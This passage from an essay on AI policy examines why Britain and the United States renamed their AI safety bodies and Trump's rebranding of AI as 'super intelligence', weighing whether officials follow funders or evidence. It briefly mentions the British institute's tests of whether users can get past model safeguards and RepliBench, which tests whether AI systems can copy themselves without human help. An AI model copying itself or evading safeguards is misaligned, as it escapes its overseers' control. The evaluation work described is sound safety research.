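Trump has been more open about wanting to play the risk down. In *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Walker (2026) reports that he told the United Nations his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and compared doomsday warnings to a hoax. Walker also writes that Trump faced protests over data centres, worries about jobs, and warnings from advisers that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. A leader in that position has an obvious reason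 to want a better-sounding name for AI.

The name came with a promise of light regulation. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

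A small calculation shows when reassurance pays. Suppose a minister gains G from sounding calm, mostly through investment and friendlier allies. If a serious AI incident happens while she is in office, people will remember what she said, and the blame will cost her B. If the chance of such an incident is p, she does better to reassure people as long as

G > p × B

With G = 5 and B = 100, she should sound calm while the chance is below 5% and start warning once it is higher. This could explain why British ministers talked mostly about growth in early 2025 and about losing control of AI in late 2026, after a summer of incidents, even if none of them had become more honest or more fearful.

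But a government that simply followed the evidence would also have warned more after that summer. Incidents the public never hears about could distinguish between the two explanations. A minister who mainly fears blame can ignore a secret near miss, at least until it leaks, but a minister who follows the evidence will respond to it as strongly as to a public near miss. If the government releases the institute's confidential reports from these years, historians could compare their dates with those of ministers' speeches.

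The new names aren't very calming, which is a problem for this explanation. "Security" suggests enemies. Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that "superintelligence" makes one school of thinkers imagine doomsday, because they use the word for a machine people might not be able to control. Even Trump said on 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

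Governments also took on more work on AI's dangers as the word "safety" fell out of use. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order Trump signed in June 2026 required agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems. A government may well be preparing for AI's dangers even when it sounds relaxed about them in public.

### Checking the explanations against what happened

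Each explanation implies something about who would choose the name and what would happen afterwards. The last two columns show what happened in Britain and the United States.

| | If officials don't depend on fear | If officials use the words that bring in money | If governments gain by playing risk down | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of name | Officials suggest it or don't mind it | Officials suggest it once they know what the sponsor will pay for | Political leaders impose it | The minister | The commerce secretary, then the president |
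| Content of the work | Follows the evidence | Moves towards the sponsor's favourite subjects | Loses subjects that embarrass companies or allies | Bias out, crime in, loss of control kept | Cyber and weapons kept; reports mostly on Chinese models |
| Staff | The same specialists stay | New posts in the favourite subjects | Fewer posts, or more obedient leaders | Growth, with a new crime team | About 30; two directors gone in 2026 |
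| Funding | Has little to do with the name | Rises, or escapes a cut | Goes to promoting AI instead | Flat until October 2026 | Flat |
| Public warnings | Follow the test results | Describe the old dangers in the sponsor's terms | Become rarer and milder | Became graver | Became rarer from mid-2026 |

The row on the content of the British work is the most informative, because Kyle made a claim about it that people can check. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but it did change slightly. In the same document he added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child abuse. His letter also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them.

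Kyle also told Parliament that the institute's priorities hadn't changed. That wasn't quite true of bias. As Meyer pointed out, the institute had looked at how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects. In his letter, Kyle assigned the work on bias to other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition the government had launched in 2023 with up to £400,000, a tiny amount compared with the institute's budget. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, told Meyer he wasn't sure that anyone still had a plan for these harms.

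In his letter ten days after the announcement, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves". This counts against Meyer's other view, that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running out of control.

The institute's research also supports this. In May 2024, under its old name, it published tests of five models that covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the ability to act without supervision, and how easily users could get past safeguards. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help, an ability closely tied to the risk of losing control of them.

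The institute also kept some of its social research. Later in 2025 its researchers published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with AI models, to test how much the models could change their minds. A government that wanted the institute to study only weapons and hacking would not have chosen this subject. The institute therefore seems to have lost its work on bias but kept most of the rest, and Kyle's "won't change" was roughly true.

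This doesn't fit well with the idea that Britain renamed the institute to play risk down. The new name could help ministers in Washington and with investors while the institute's researchers carried on much as before. It fits only moderately well with the idea that officials do what their funders want. The sponsor certainly wanted the crime team, but Kyle announced it himself, and the institute went on publishing work that nobody in government had made a public priority.

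In the United States, the centre's work began to change before it was renamed. In March 2025 NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the outside researchers who worked with the centre, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart had reported on models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, but after the renaming most of the centre's public assessments were of Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek in September 2025.

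An official who wanted to please this administration would have made that change, and so would a government that wanted to play down the dangers of American AI. A third explanation is that American companies, which let the centre test their models under agreements, may prefer to receive the results privately, whereas DeepSeek could not object to publication.

The US centre mostly stopped publishing its test reports in June 2026, a year after it lost the word "safety" from its name. The White House's struggle for control explains this much better than the name does. The centre still works on dangers under its third name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which the centre released for comment in November, is draft guidance on "uplift", testers' usual term for how much AI helps people do something, such as make a weapon. The guidance covers methods, not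 the results of any particular test, so it doesn't show that the centre is free to issue warnings again.

The Pentagon case shows that a new name can hide other changes. Stanley promised that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". But *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's redesigned website now listed only two officials, and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran Maven, its best-known military AI system. Similarly, the AI testers' list of published reports reveals more about them than their name does.

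### Making the theory risk something

A desire for money could plausibly explain both why officials called their work "safety" in 2023 and why they dropped the word in 2025. But someone who knew only that officials want larger grants could not have predicted in 2022 which word they would use in 2025. If a theory makes adopting a word and dropping it equally likely, neither is evidence for the theory.

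A renaming can support the theory only if someone writes down the sponsor's wishes before it happens. This is difficult because governments want many things at once. Someone who read the British government's plans in January 2025, which were mostly about growth, might well have guessed that the institute's new name would include "opportunity" or "adoption". Another reader, who had noticed that ministers also promised to protect national security, would have come closer. Unless critics rank the wishes in advance, for instance by how much the government spends on each, they can always find one that fits the new name.

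The American record allows a rough test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, lists Trump's actions on AI: cutting regulation, keeping ideologically biased models out of government, opposing a patchwork of state laws and publishing a cyber strategy. From this list, a critic could have predicted that the centre would keep "innovation" in its next name, as it did, though hardly anyone would have predicted the addition of "super". The critic would have expected the concern about ideology to lead to more reports on propaganda in Chinese models, but the centre stopped publishing them.

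When NASA changes its vocabulary on the president's orders, the change is also weak evidence of its motives, because its staff would obey whether or not they wanted a larger budget. What people do without an order is better evidence. Hendrix mentions that Elon Musk said he would put "SI" in the name of his AI company and that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term in a call with investors, although the order didn't apply to either of them. Giella found that half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names, which suggests that the scientists there were doing no more than they had to.

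A testable version of the theory would ignore what agencies are called, since ministers choose the names. It might predict that when a sponsor's published priorities change, an agency will shift its research, hiring and warnings towards the new priorities within 18 months, without being ordered to and by more than the evidence can explain.

The last condition needs a comparison. Suppose an institute devotes 10% of its papers to a subject, the government makes that subject a priority, and 18 months later the share is 25%. Part of the increase may reflect new discoveries. If the share among independent testers with no government grant rose from 10% to 20% over the same period, discoveries probably account for 10 of the 15 percentage points, and the sponsor's influence could explain only the other five. The theory would fail if the independent testers' share rose as much as the institute's,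 if the institute's share did not change, or if the institute moved towards subjects that the government had disowned.

Critics can try this in Britain, where Burnham made human control of AI a public priority in November 2026. The institute should therefore publish more papers on that subject by mid-2028, and the increase should be larger than among independent testers. Critics should also count the institute's papers on crime, Kyle's priority, which should decrease if funding for that work does.

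In the United States, the test could rely on words after all, because Congress funds the centre while Trump commands its staff, and the two will soon use different terms. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has guaranteed that from January Congress will not call AI "SI", except for models at or near true superintelligence. If the centre's officials care most about funding, "AI" should reappear in the budget documents they send to Congress, even though the order forbids the term wherever the law allows. If they keep writing "SI" to legislators who dislike the term, they probably fear the president more than they want the money.
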